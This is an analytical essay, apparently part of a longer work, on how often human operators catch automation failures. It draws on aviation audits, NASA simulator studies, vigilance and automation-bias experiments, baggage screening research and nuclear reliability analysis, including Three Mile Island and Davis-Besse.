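The first obstacle is that most formal inquiries examine events that caused harm. Investigators also look into some serious incidents that ended well, but the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group (2013), an FAA advisory panel of regulators, airlines, manufacturers, pilots and researchers, found that investigators' reports rarely describe what the crew did right.

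Voluntary reports cover more events than accident records do. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System receives almost 2,000 a week. But people choose what to report, so the number of reports about a problem doesn't show how common it is. Operators told Holbrook and colleagues that they saw adapting to routine disturbances as part of the job, and so not something to report. A pilot who notices the autopilot heading for the wrong altitude and corrects it may not remember it after landing.

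Military secrecy adds to the problem. The public knows about some of the smaller American missile alarms of the late 1970s only because the government declassified documents about them. If an air-defence crew recognises a mislabelled airliner and holds fire, its logs may also stay classified for decades.

Searching beyond accident reports can turn up many more cases. Fucke, Nicholson and Mumaw (2012), who worked at Boeing, searched company and outside databases for flights with unreliable airspeed readings. They found a relatively large number of in-flight events besides the well-known accidents, with an overall rate of about one per ten million flight hours. Such a search still misses events that nobody reported, so the true rate may be higher.

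### Famous saves

The saves that do become public are the dramatic ones. *The Contributions of Human Operators to Safety and Risk Mitigation* (Sarter, Panesar and Bhardwaj, 2023), a study for the FAA, examines 14 accidents chosen because the crew had prevented the worst outcome. Like accident records, this sample is selected by outcome, but for success instead of failure.

The cases are good evidence of what pilots can do. Crews recognised when a checklist didn't fit their situation and adapted it, and some solved new problems by trial and error. The cases are much weaker evidence of why some crews do better than others. Sarter and colleagues list calmness, persistence and a military flying background among the things that contributed to safe outcomes, but a sample of successes can't show whether these were less common among crews that crashed. Their comparison of five accidents in which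 both engines stopped is a better test, because some of those flights ended much worse than others. But five flights in different circumstances are too few to separate the effect of the crew's skill from the effects of altitude, weather and luck.

Few of the 14 accidents involved an operator stopping an automation error. Qantas 72, whose computers pushed the nose down, is an exception. Most of the others began with a failed engine or other physical damage.

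Retellings can also exaggerate what an operator prevented. In January 2009, birds disabled both engines of US Airways Flight 1549, and the captain landed the aircraft on the Hudson River. The NTSB concluded that ditching gave the best chance of a survivable accident. This is a weaker claim than saying everyone would have died if he had tried for a runway. The NTSB also found that the Airbus's automatic protection against flying at too steep an angle had helped, so popular accounts that leave out the software give the pilots too much credit. Similarly, Stanislav Petrov correctly rejected a false alarm, and later retellings credited him with saving the world.

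### Audits of ordinary flights

The best way to avoid both kinds of selection is to choose flights before anyone knows how they will end. In a Line Operations Safety Audit (LOSA), trained observers sit in the cockpit on a random sample of an airline's normal flights. They record threats (anything that complicates the flight and might reduce its safety margin), the crew's errors, and how the crew handled both.

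The working group had summary data from 9,155 such flights around the world. It compared them with 26 accidents, 20 major incidents and 734 voluntary incident reports, all chosen because they involved the systems that control an aircraft's flight path. It also interviewed 11 operators, six manufacturers and a training organisation.

The group concluded that pilots often reduce risk and that the aviation system is designed to rely on this. Only about one flight in ten went exactly as the crew had first entered it into the flight computer. Observers recorded bad weather as a threat on almost 60% of flights and an aircraft malfunction on 20%. New kinds of operation are sometimes approved with less capable equipment because pilots are expected to make up for its limitations. For example, some stored holding patterns are wrong, and pilots have to check them against a chart.

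The group also found that pilots sometimes rely too much on automation and hesitate to intervene. Pilots were overconfident in the automation in roughly a quarter of the accidents, and were out of the control loop and unprepared to take over in more than half. These percentages have the same weakness as the 80% figure, because pilots may be just as overconfident on many flights that land safely.

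For some errors, the audits provide a rate on ordinary flights to compare with the rate in accidents. Crews had failed to check each other's inputs and actions properly in almost 60% of the accidents, more than twice the share on ordinary flights. If the two figures were comparable, flights with this error would have accidents more than three times as often as flights without it. They probably aren't, because investigators with a wreck and a cockpit recording look harder for mistakes than an observer on a routine flight. The working group also warned that its sources did not match one to one. Still, the comparison is better evidence that the error matters than the accident figure alone, and it also shows that most flights with the error end safely.

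Observers can measure how crews deal with everyday problems, but audits cover too few flights to show how often crews catch the rare faults that would otherwise be fatal. At the worldwide accident rate for jets, a sample of 9,155 flights has about a 1.5% chance of including an accident. It will also contain few or no faults as rare as unreliable airspeed. Crews may also be more careful with an observer behind them.

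The observers' forms also limit what gets recorded. Holbrook and colleagues point out that LOSA has detailed codes for threats and errors but leaves good performance mostly to written comments. It also concentrates on how crews respond to threats, so it can miss a pilot who avoids a threat by slowing down early. Even so, LOSA was the only source the working group could identify that explicitly collected data on positive behaviour in normal operations.

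### The estimate of 157,000 interventions

Holbrook, a NASA psychologist, used the working group's malfunction figure in a thought experiment about how much accident statistics leave out. From 2007 to 2016, the world's jets made 244 million departures and had 388 accidents, or one for every 629,000 flights. If human error contributed to 80% of the accidents, that makes 310. If pilots dealt with a malfunction on 20% of the flights that ended safely, that makes 48.8 million. Dividing 48.8 million by 310 gives about 157,000. The same sum for a single accident is

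629,000 × 0.2 ÷ 0.8 ≈ 157,000.

NASA's *The Important Data You Don't See* (2024) presents the result as the number of times pilots "intervened to keep flights safe" for each accident that human error contributed to. The article appeared in the magazine of the Air Line Pilots Association, a union that campaigns against smaller flight crews.

The arithmetic is right, but later accounts changed what the 20% described. The working group reported that malfunctions were a threat on 20% of normal flights. Holbrook wrote that pilots intervened to manage malfunctions on 20% of flights, and by 2024 those interventions were described as keeping flights safe. But a malfunction can complicate a flight without endangering it, and many would have led to a delay, a diversion or nothing at all if the crew had ignored them.

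What matters is the share of malfunctions that would have caused an accident without the pilots' action. Nobody has measured it, but its effect on the estimate is easy to calculate:

| Malfunctions that would have caused an accident without the pilots | Accidents prevented per accident involving human error |
|---|---|
| All | 157,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 157 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 16 |
| 1 in 157,000 | 1 |
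| 1 in 1 million | 0.16 |

Although 157,000 is not a count of saves, the thought experiment makes a good case that pilots' saves could greatly outnumber their fatal mistakes, since they would do so even if only one malfunction in 10,000 was that dangerous.

The working group's data are only weak evidence of how dangerous the malfunctions were. Investigators identified a malfunction as a factor in 15% of the 26 accidents, no higher than the 20% on ordinary flights. The share was over 50% in the major incidents, which the group treated as cases where pilots had contained the malfunction. This suggests that the typical malfunction is not very dangerous with a crew on board, perhaps because it is harmless anyway or because crews are very good at handling it. But 15% of 26 is only four accidents, so the true share could easily be above 20%.

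The estimate also uses different standards for successes and failures. It counts every flight on which pilots handled a malfunction, however minor, but counts human errors only when they contributed to an accident. This leaves out errors that crews corrected or that did no harm. On ordinary flights, poor cross-checking alone may be about as common as malfunctions. If successes and failures were counted by the same standard, the ratio would be far below 157,000 to one.

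The 20% includes all kinds of equipment trouble, so it is the wrong starting point for estimating how often operators catch automation errors. A pilot who deals with a leaking pump, for example, has not corrected a computer. The pilots' advantage also depends on what they are compared with. An airliner designed to fly without pilots would have software for handling common malfunctions, so pilots would do better only in the cases that the software got wrong.

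### NASA's simulator experiments

NASA and the FAA tried to measure the pilot's contribution directly. They recruited 36 airline pilots, in 18 crews from five airlines, to fly from Denver to Albuquerque in a Boeing 737-800 simulator with a live air traffic controller. Some flights had the normal two pilots and some had only one. On others, one pilot rested in the cockpit, with sight and sound blocked, and could return to duty two minutes after the other pilot learned of a failure. The researchers introduced six kinds of failure, two of which began without an alert.

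Kramer and colleagues report on one of these, a hydraulic leak shortly before the descent. The leak disconnected one of the two autopilots, if that one was engaged, and forced the crew to lower the landing gear by hand. Six crews faced it in each arrangement, and all 18 flights landed safely at Albuquerque.

Two-pilot crews started the correct checklist after an average of 0.9 minutes, and crews in the other two arrangements took about three times as long. For crews with a resting pilot, most of the gap came from a two-minute wait that the researchers imposed. Once they started, the crews did not differ significantly in how long they took to finish.

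Two of the six single pilots lost track of what the aircraft was doing. One captain meant to hold altitude but had selected a different autopilot mode, and the aircraft lost almost 2,000 feet in 20 seconds before he noticed. A first officer worked through checklists for almost ten minutes without engaging the autopilot that still worked, while the aircraft made a 12,000-foot descent that was within his clearance but that he hadn't expected. In another case, a captain returning from rest assumed that the first officer had completed the opening steps of the checklist, so he left the hydraulic pumps running, which could have started a fire.

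Etherington, Collins and colleagues (2017) used the same approach in *Quantifying Pilot Contribution to Flight Safety During an In-Flight Airspeed Failure* to study false airspeed readings, the kind of fault that preceded the loss of Air France 447. Werfelman (2018) summarises the whole experiment in *Cutting Back?*. Every crew and every pilot flying alone landed safely in all six kinds of failure, including false airspeed readings. Pilots made errors in all three arrangements (two pilots, one pilot with a resting colleague who could return, and one pilot alone), and made more when alone than when a colleague could return. Two-pilot crews used checklists more accurately and kept closer to the intended flight path. The pilots rated flying alone with a failure as generally unacceptable.

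These results support having a second pilot, at least in a cockpit designed for two. They provide much less evidence about the value of having any pilot, because every flight had at least one. A direct test would have needed a version of the aircraft in which the automation handled the leak by itself, which did not exist. Six flights are also too few to establish how safe a single pilot is. Even if single pilots crashed in 39% of hydraulic failures like this one, there would still be a one-in-twenty chance of six safe landings in a row.

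The pilots also knew they were in a safety experiment and may have expected something to fail, so their safe landings don't show that airspeed faults are easy to handle in service. Etherington, Kramer and colleagues note that unreliable airspeed has contributed to many loss-of-control accidents and can still confuse skilled pilots despite new training, checklists and aircraft features.

### Safety-II and its critics

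Much of NASA's work on pilots' successes draws on the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel, who distinguishes two ways of thinking about safety. In *Safety-I*, safety means that as few things as possible go wrong. Analysts look for the causes of failures and try to remove them, and they tend to see variation in how people work as a threat. In *Safety-II*, it means that as many things as possible go right. In this view, people constantly adjust their work to conditions that no procedure fully anticipated, and analysts should study how those adjustments succeed.

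One practical argument for Safety-II is that studying everyday work provides data on every flight. When accidents are very rare, counting them is a slow way to find out whether a change has helped. Holbrook and colleagues cite an estimate that in a system with one fatal accident in ten million operations, an improvement could take up to six years to show in the statistics. By then so much else will have changed that nobody could be sure what caused the improvement.

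Another argument is that real work differs from the written plan. Researchers compared more than ten million flights into 32 American airports with the published arrival routes. Only 12.4% stayed within 300 feet of the required altitudes and a mile of the route's centreline throughout. An analyst who looked only at a crash might treat such a deviation as a cause, without realising how common it is. But Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that the data don't show why flights deviated from the routes. Some crews may have been avoiding storms.

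Nancy Leveson objects to blaming operators for bad design, but she is also a prominent critic of Safety-II. In *Safety III* (2020), she argued that Hollnagel's Safety-I bears little resemblance to what safety engineers have done for decades. The Boeing 737 MAX offers some support for her argument, since Boeing already counted on pilots to respond correctly when it rated the hazard, though it expected too much of them.

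A good outcome also doesn't prove that the behaviour before it was good. Airlines generally tell crews to abandon a landing if the aircraft is not at the right speed and on the right path by a set height. In the LOSA data, crews abandoned only 3% of the approaches that failed to meet such criteria. Another 87% ended in landings within all limits, and 10% ended in safe landings outside some limit, for instance a little too far down the runway. Almost all the abandoned approaches also exceeded some limit, such as the maximum speed for the flaps.

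The 97% could reflect skilled flying, or it could mean that crews are learning from repeated success to ignore a rule that matters on the rare day when the runway is short and wet. The outcomes alone can't show which explanation is right. The working group observed more generally that pilots don't follow procedures partly because nothing bad seems to happen when they don't.

Holbrook and colleagues avoid the worst of this problem. They treat the two approaches as complementary and criticise existing classifications for confusing good behaviour with good results. They define safety to include both the presence of desired behaviour and the absence of undesired behaviour. This definition seems right, but someone still has to decide which behaviour is desirable, and the evidence for that often comes from accidents.

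### Newer ways to record successes

Holbrook and colleagues looked for successful interventions in the data that aircraft record on every flight. They took 1,000 flights, half of which had been flying too fast at 1,000 feet, and used machine learning to find the patterns that usually came before the excess speed. They then searched the other flights for the same patterns. In one, the pilot had reset the target speed early enough to avoid the problem, and in another the pilot had slowed the descent.

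This method is attractive because the flights that went wrong give some idea of what would have happened to the others. The counterfactual is rough, though, since the algorithm may raise its estimate of the risk on flights that would have slowed down anyway. Flying too fast at 1,000 feet is also much less serious than a crash. The recorder stores what the pilot did but not why, so researchers need interviews to tell a deliberate correction from a lucky one.

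Interviews and surveys have weaknesses too. In a survey of air traffic controllers that Holbrook describes, 92% reported showing resilience at work at least once a day. Such behaviour may well be routine, but people are not neutral judges of their own resilience. Air traffic organisations in Britain and Ireland have instead sent observers to record controllers' good practice, such as how they scan their displays and listen to pilots, before anything goes wrong.

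Larger data sets can help researchers study rare events. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, has used data from 30 million flights over five years to measure how pilots perform, focusing on stalls and on aircraft that came too close together. Even that many flights would include few of the most informative faults. Assuming two hours per flight, the rate Boeing's researchers found would give about six cases of unreliable airspeed.

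By 2024, NASA was working with airlines and the pilots' union on ways to combine different kinds of safety data and find patterns in how crews adapt. The Flight Safety Foundation, an international non-profit, has a project with a similar aim called Learning From All Operations. To calculate a catch rate, such programmes would have to record every automation error, harmful or not, note who noticed it, and estimate what would have happened if nobody had. Self-driving car companies can attempt that estimate by simulating the seconds after a driver takes over. The estimate is harder for an airliner because an uncorrected error may take many minutes to become dangerous, and an alarm, a controller or the other pilot might have caught it in the meantime.

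## Laboratory tests of how often people notice rare failures

An observer in a cockpit could wait years without seeing a dangerous automation fault. Psychologists instead plant faults in a task, so they know how many there were to catch. This work began during the Second World War, when the Royal Air Force asked for help with radar operators who seemed to miss more signals the longer they were on watch.

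### Time on watch

Norman Mackworth, a psychologist at Cambridge, tested how well people notice rare signals. Young servicemen watched a pointer that moved round a blank clock face one step a second, and pressed a key when it jumped two steps at once. These jumps came 12 times every half-hour, or about once in 150 steps. Mackworth reported in 1948 that the men missed about 16% of the jumps in the first half-hour and 26% in the second. By the end of two hours they were missing 28%, so most of the decline in vigilance came early. A telephone message asking them to do better restored their performance for a while, which suggests that they could still see the jumps.

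Grier, Warm and colleagues (2003) concluded in *The Vigilance Decrement Reflects Limitations in Effortful Attention, Not Mindlessness* that watching for rare signals takes effort that people can't keep up. They measured the workload and stress that people felt during vigilance tasks to test whether such people simply drift off.

Professional baggage screeners sustain their performance better than Mackworth's servicemen did. European rules limit them to 20 minutes of X-ray images at a time, probably because of the early vigilance experiments. Buser (2023), in *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, had screeners work for an hour in a laboratory, some with a ten-minute break every 20 minutes and some with none. Neither group got worse at telling dangerous bags from harmless ones, and the breaks made no difference. In a four-month field study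 at a European airport, the share of threats that screeners caught fell with time only when they had many images to check each minute. Screeners must decide about every bag, which may keep them more engaged than watching a pointer would.

### A monitor that nearly always works

Mackworth's servicemen had one task and no automation to help them. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) gave 24 volunteers three tasks on one screen: tracking a target, managing fuel tanks and monitoring engine gauges. An automated system also monitored the gauges and corrected most of the faults, which occurred at a rate of 16 every ten minutes. The volunteers had to notice and correct the rest.

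For some volunteers, the automation corrected the same share of faults throughout, either 14 out of 16 or nine out of 16. For others, it switched between these two levels every ten minutes. Volunteers with the steady system caught about 33% of the faults it missed, while those with the changeable system caught about 82%. The gap appeared after about 20 minutes. Volunteers with the steady system caught a similar share at either level, so high reliability can't be the whole reason they stopped checking.

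When the volunteers had only the gauges to watch, they caught nearly all the faults the automation missed, regardless of how it behaved. They could therefore see the faults, but when they had other work, they shifted their attention to the tasks that weren't automated.

The engineering psychologist Neville Moray objected to calling this complacency. Someone doing three tasks at once can't watch everything, so even the best schedule of glances will miss some faults. To show that people checked too little, an experimenter has to work out how often they should have checked. The objection is fair, but it changes who is to blame more than it changes the catch rate. If a worker who divides attention sensibly among three tasks catches a third of the faults, the problem is how the employer has set up the job.

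Even a steady system in this experiment failed at least 12 times an hour. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) came closer to real conditions by having the automation fail only once in a 30-minute session. Only about half of the volunteers who had other tasks noticed the failure, and this group was less likely to notice it in the last ten minutes than in the first ten.

### Missed events and wrong advice

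Automation can also tell people to do the wrong thing. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the best-known comparison of the two kinds of failure in 1999. Skitka describes the experiment in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students flew a simplified flight simulator, tracking a target with a joystick while responding to gauges and to points on a map. Half had an automated aid that announced each event and told them what to do. The experimenters said that the aid was sometimes wrong but that the gauges and map were always right.

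Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong directive on another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), compared with 0.18 (3%) for students without an aid. Students followed 65% of the wrong directives, although the correct information was on the same screen, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six.

On average, these students underestimated the aid, guessing that its directives were right 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%. They could doubt the aid in general and still fail to check it in a particular case.

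In Skitka's experiment, the students did only slightly better than the aid would have done alone. The aid would have got 88 of the 100 events right if it could have pressed the buttons itself, and students working with it got 88.67 right. They caught 5.64 of its 12 errors but went wrong on 4.97 of the 88 events where it was right, which cancelled nearly all the benefit. In the terms used earlier, *d* was 47% and *f* was 5.6%. At those rates, the students would have made matters worse if the aid had been wrong on fewer than about 11% of events. Some of the 4.97 were probably slips or late responses by people busy with a joystick rather than decisions to overrule the aid, but they would still count as errors in a cockpit.

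Students without the aid got only 83.68 events right, so the aid helped overall. Students with it got about 11 more of the ordinary events right, but about six fewer of the 12 on which it failed.

Professional pilots made the same mistakes. In 1998 Mosier, Skitka, Heers and Burdick reported an experiment in which 25 airline pilots who were used to computerised cockpits flew a simulator. The pilots missed about 55% of the automation failures that came without an alert. Every pilot who received a false engine-fire message shut the engine down, although the engine instruments looked normal. Many later remembered other signs of fire that had not been there. The *Vincennes* crew similarly remembered a descent that had not happened.

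People can follow a machine's wrong advice because they never look at the other evidence, because they look at it without taking it in, or because they weigh it and decide that the machine is more likely to be right. The remedy depends on the cause. Alberdi et al. (2009) argue that the word "over-reliance" hides these differences and encourages employers to prescribe training for problems that training doesn't address.

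### How rarity raises misses

In a 2005 experiment without automation, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers search cluttered, baggage-like images for tools. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when one image in a hundred did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025).

People seem to demand more evidence before reporting something they don't expect to see. Signal detection theory separates this *threshold* from a person's ability to tell a signal from noise. Suppose that an operator forms an impression of how wrong a reading looks, and scores it on a scale. Normal readings average 0 and faulty ones average 2, both with a standard deviation of 1, so they overlap. The operator reports a fault whenever the score is above some threshold. The best threshold is

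1 + ½ ln[(1 − *q*) / (*qR*)]

where *q* is the share of readings that are faulty, and *R* is how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm.

| Faulty readings | Cost of a miss compared with a false alarm | Best threshold | Faults missed | False alarms on normal readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | Equal | 1.0 | 16% | 16% |
| 1 in 100 | Equal | 3.3 | 90% | 0.05% |
| 1 in 100 | 100 times | 1.0 | 16% | 16% |
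| 1 in 10,000 | 100 times | 3.3 | 90% | 0.05% |

The operator's ability to tell faulty readings from normal ones is the same in every row. Suppose 100 of 10,000 readings are faulty. An operator who kept the threshold for reporting a fault at 1.0 would miss 16 faults and raise about 1,570 false alarms. Raising the threshold to 3.3 would produce 90 misses and about five false alarms, reducing total errors from nearly 1,590 to about 95. This is a sensible trade if misses and false alarms are equally bad, but the operator then hardly helps, because accepting every reading without looking would produce 100 errors.

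In the third row, a miss is a hundred times worse, so the operator should go back to reporting faults freely, even though 16% of normal readings will then set off a false alarm. Few workplaces would tolerate that many false alarms. In the last row, faults are rare enough to cancel the effect of the higher stakes.

The threshold explanation has held up well. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much less willing to report one, by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, but their ability to tell targets from other objects didn't change reliably. The opposite shift can occur when targets are common. *The Limits of Visual Inspection* (Schneier, 2010) quotes the abstract of an experiment in which false alarms increased when 98% of the simulated bags contained a target.

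People also stop looking sooner when targets are rare. In experiments described in *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, they looked at fewer of the objects in each image. Some misses may come from pressing the wrong key, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, because someone who has answered "nothing there" many times in a row gets used to pressing that key.

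Caruso and colleagues give reasons to think published experiments overstate the effect. The larger studies found smaller shifts, perhaps because small studies with unimpressive results went unpublished. The shift was also bigger when people learned after each image whether they had been right. Such feedback keeps reminding them that targets are rare, and many real jobs don't provide it. The shift disappeared in some recent experiments without feedback, on tasks such as spotting road hazards or leukaemia cells. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no extra misses for rare targets even among novices, perhaps because the task was easy.

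### Evidence from baggage screening

Airport screeners do detect threats less reliably when threats are rare. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes a 2013 study by Wolfe and colleagues in which screeners examined five sets of X-rays. Threats were rare in every set but the fourth. The screeners did better on that set, and some of the improvement carried over to the fifth.

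People miss extremely rare targets even more often. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches from a smartphone game about airport security and found that players were very poor at detecting the rarest items. Detection followed the logarithm of frequency, so each tenfold drop in an item's frequency lowered the detection rate by about the same amount. Players of a phone game may not be trying very hard, but no laboratory could have run enough searches to study items that rare.

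Airport software adds images of weapons to the X-rays of some passengers' bags and records whether the screener reacts. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed almost 1.2 million of these images, shown to 728 screeners over four years. Screeners who caught more of them also did better in covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint, so the scores measure a relevant skill. They don't show how often a screener would catch a real bomb, because real bombs are far rarer than the planted threats, which appeared in about one bag in 34.

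Officials can run covert tests seldom enough to keep threats rare. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites a miss rate as high as 95% for baggage screeners in such tests. But testers can carry items under their clothing, so the X-ray screener isn't responsible for every miss.

### Whether more automation makes failures worse

Skitka's aid improved performance on ordinary events and worsened it on the events where the aid failed. Many researchers think automation usually involves this trade-off. In 2014 Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. A system with a low degree of automation might highlight the information a person needs, while one with a high degree chooses an action or carries it out. With more automation, people performed better and had less work as long as everything ran normally.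 When the automation failed, they performed worse and understood less about the state of the system. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. The harm was greatest once the automation went beyond analysing information and began choosing actions.

Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning doubt that the predicted trade-off applies to complex workplaces, since most of the experiments used simplified tasks. In their 2020 study of licensed operators in a realistic nuclear control-room simulator, more automation did not produce the trade-off. They have also argued that experimenters define "automation failure" too narrowly. In a typical experiment, the automation gives a wrong answer or stops, and the person has a simple way to correct the problem. The 737 MAX crews faced a harder problem because their software was working as designed on a false reading.

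Defenders of the trade-off can reasonably reply that the simulator study's sample was small, so its failure to find an effect is weak evidence that there is none. Suppose that more automation cut the share of crews who caught a failure from 80% to 60%. If each crew faced one failure, an experimenter would need about 80 crews at each level of automation to have an 80% chance of detecting that drop. No nuclear simulator study can recruit that many. Repeating scenarios and using finer measures than "caught" or "missed" would reduce the number, but probably not by enough to rule out a moderate loss.

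The direction of the effect seems well established for people working alone on simple tasks, but its size in a control room is unknown. Crews there have alarms, written procedures and colleagues, which could make up for some or all of the loss. Jamieson and Skraaning are right that designers shouldn't apply the laboratory figure to a plant.

### Training, colleagues and accountability

Skitka ran a second experiment to see what would help. In it, 144 students, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs, used the same simulator with an aid that again made six errors of each kind. Some students learned only that they could check the aid's directives, and others that they must. A third group also heard about the two typical errors and how to avoid them. For half the students, the word "Verify" appeared with every directive.

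Only the explanation of the errors helped. Students who heard it followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong directives, compared with 3.84 for those given the ordinary instructions. It did not help them notice events that the aid failed to announce. This makes sense, because a directive gives people something to check, but they have no cue to start checking when the aid is silent. Neither telling students that they must verify nor the on-screen prompt had a significant effect.

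A second person didn't help either. Across all conditions, students missed about 31% of the unannounced events. If two people had watched independently and each missed 31%, both would have missed the same event only about 10% of the time. But the "co-pilots" also had 75 multiplication problems to work on, so they had the same reason as the pilots to look away. An airline's second pilot is often busy too, though with work more closely related to flying the aircraft. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes experiments with baggage-like images in which having two people search together also did not reduce misses of rare targets. Of several remedies in those experiments, only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback reduced misses, and they also raised false alarms.

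Training on images also has narrow effects. According to the Illinois News Bureau, 16 volunteers who practised finding knives in X-rayed luggage got better at it, but the improvement did not carry over to knives of a different size. Professional experience does little to reduce the effect of rarity. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between novices and professionals in how far rarity shifted their thresholds.

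The effect of accountability is harder to judge. Mosier and colleagues told some pilots that they would have to answer for their performance, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whatever the experimenters had told them, checked the automation more and made fewer errors. But careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable, so this doesn't show that an employer could reduce errors by making pilots feel accountable.

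Motivation seems to help people notice rare targets somewhat more often. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that these two factors reduced people's tendency to miss targets more often when they are rare. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that people detected rare targets better when these earned a larger reward, but when the rarer targets were the more rewarding ones, frequency still influenced detection more than reward did.

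Changing the operator's job may work better than trying to change the operator. In *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) temporarily returned the monitoring task from the automation to participants, which improved how well participants monitored the automation afterwards. This worked both when everyone got the task back at a set point and when only those who were monitoring badly did.

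### From the laboratory to real operations

The main experiments planted failures far more often than real systems produce them:

| Experiment | How often there was something to catch | Share that people caught |
|---|---|---|
| Mackworth, clock test | 24 times an hour | 84% in the first half-hour, 72% in the last |
| Parasuraman and colleagues, steady automation | 12 or 42 times an hour | 33% |
| Parasuraman and colleagues, changeable automation | 12 and 42 times an hour in turn | 82% |
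| Molloy and Parasuraman, with other tasks | Once in half an hour | About half |
| Skitka, unannounced events | About 5 times an hour | 59% |
| Skitka, wrong directives | About 5 times an hour | 35% |

Boeing's researchers found one case of unreliable airspeed per ten million flight hours. At that rate, a pilot who flies 20,000 hours in a career has about a one-in-500 chance of encountering one. If pilots are more likely to miss a failure when it is rare, as people are with targets in visual search, these experiments overstate how often pilots would notice a failure that gave no alert. Sessions of an hour or two also can't reproduce the effect of years in which the automation has been right every time.

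Other differences make real operators more likely to catch failures. Missing a failure may kill a pilot but has no consequences for a student in an experiment, and the signal-detection table shows how much the consequences of a miss can change what a sensible person reports. Many real failures also produce obvious warnings. The crews of the 737 MAX flights could hear the stick shaker and feel the force on the controls, so they could easily tell that something was wrong, and the laboratory rates for silent failures don't apply to them. Their difficulty was working out which fault they had and what to do about it, which most of these experiments made simple.

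The results apply best to busy people whose automation fails silently or gives them a believable wrong answer, as when a Patriot crew saw a British jet labelled as a missile. The most relevant evidence for such cases comes from Mosier's professional pilots, who missed more than half of the unannounced failures in a realistic cockpit. Pilots on an ordinary flight may miss even more, because Mosier's pilots knew they were in an experiment and met several failures in a short time. Experiments on modern AI advice test a different kind of task, in which people usually judge an answer and don't have to monitor a system.

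## How nuclear plant risk studies credit operators

Laboratory experiments can measure how often people catch planted faults, but reactor accidents are too rare to measure this for nuclear crews. Boring and Gertman (2016), in *P-203*, a training course for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), cite an estimate that human error was a root cause of 65% to 85% of incidents in commercial nuclear power. Like the similar figure for airliners, the estimate leaves out the times people prevented an incident.

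Nuclear engineers try to fill the gap by calculation. In a probabilistic risk assessment, they list the ways a plant's core could be damaged and estimate how likely each is. *Human reliability analysis* (HRA) is the part that deals with people. An analyst identifies the human actions that matter and gives each a human error probability.

### Event trees

In a pressurised-water reactor, water in a sealed loop carries heat from the core to the steam generators, where it boils a separate supply of water called feedwater. If the feedwater stops, the steam generators dry out and the core needs another source of cooling. Analysts draw what could happen next as an *event tree*, which starts with the loss of feedwater and branches wherever a system or person could succeed or fail. They multiply the probabilities along a path through the tree to get the chance of that sequence.

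Suppose a plant loses its main feedwater once in ten years, the automatic backup fails one time in a thousand, and the crew then fails to restore cooling by hand one time in a hundred. The chance of core damage from this sequence is 0.1 × 0.001 × 0.01, or one in a million per year. Without a crew it would be one in 10,000. The analyst has therefore credited the crew with stopping 99 of every 100 such accidents.

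Human errors enter the calculation in three places:

- Before the event, someone may leave equipment disabled, for instance by forgetting to reopen a valve after maintenance. This raises the chance that the backup fails.
- A mistake may start the event. Analysts usually include such mistakes in their estimate of how often the event happens.
- After the event starts, the crew may fail to do what the procedures require.

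The method therefore counts people as both a cause of accidents and a defence against them, although maintenance staff, not operators, make many of the errors that occur before an accident begins.

Nuclear plant risk studies, however, have a large gap in that they seldom include wrong overrides, such as a crew deciding to switch off a pump that is working properly. They usually include only failures to act, such as a crew not starting a pump. Presley, Parry and colleagues (2016) explain in *Use of Minimum Bounds for Joint Human Error Probabilities in PRA* that analysts generally assume operators trust and follow their procedures.

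### Three Mile Island, 1979

Operators made that kind of wrong override in the reactor accident at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, on 28 March 1979. A minor malfunction in the feedwater side led the reactor to shut down automatically. Backup feedwater was unavailable at first because staff had failed to return the system to service. A relief valve then opened to lower the pressure in the sealed loop and stuck open, so cooling water escaped.

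The indicator light did not show the valve's true position, and the operators did not realise that the plant was losing water. Emergency pumps started automatically to replace it, but the operators reduced their flow. Boring and Gertman explain that the operators' training had put too much emphasis on never letting the pressurizer, a tank that controls the pressure in the loop, fill completely. The operators also relied on too few instruments and didn't understand the plant well enough to interpret the other signs of trouble. Part of the core melted, and a small amount of radioactive material escaped.

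The operators accepted an error when they believed the indicator light, and they wrongly overrode the automation when they cut back the pumps. If they had left the pumps alone, the core would probably have stayed under water. Under the strict standard, both the operators and the people who designed the indicator and the training caused the accident.

### Davis-Besse, 1985

At the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, operators helped cause a loss of cooling and then ended it. On 9 June 1985 the plant was running at 90% power when it lost its main feedwater, which *Root cause analysis of the June 9, 1985, Davis-Besse event* traces to a failed capacitor. An operator tried to start the backup feedwater by hand but pressed the wrong buttons, which signalled a loss of steam pressure, as if a pipe had broken. The control system responded by closing the valves that supplied backup water to the steam generators.

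The crew could not simply undo the mistake because the valves failed to reopen. NRC's *Issue 122* lists this as a common failure that could disable the whole backup system. Both steam generators dried out and pressure rose in the sealed loop. The relief valve opened three times and was slow to close the third time, according to the NRC. Operators left the control room, worked on the equipment directly, and restored feedwater before the core was damaged.

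It is less clear than at Three Mile Island what would have happened without the operators. The automation might have started the backup correctly if the operator had waited, but the equipment also had faults, and without a crew nobody could have gone to the valves and pumps.

### Checks that fail together

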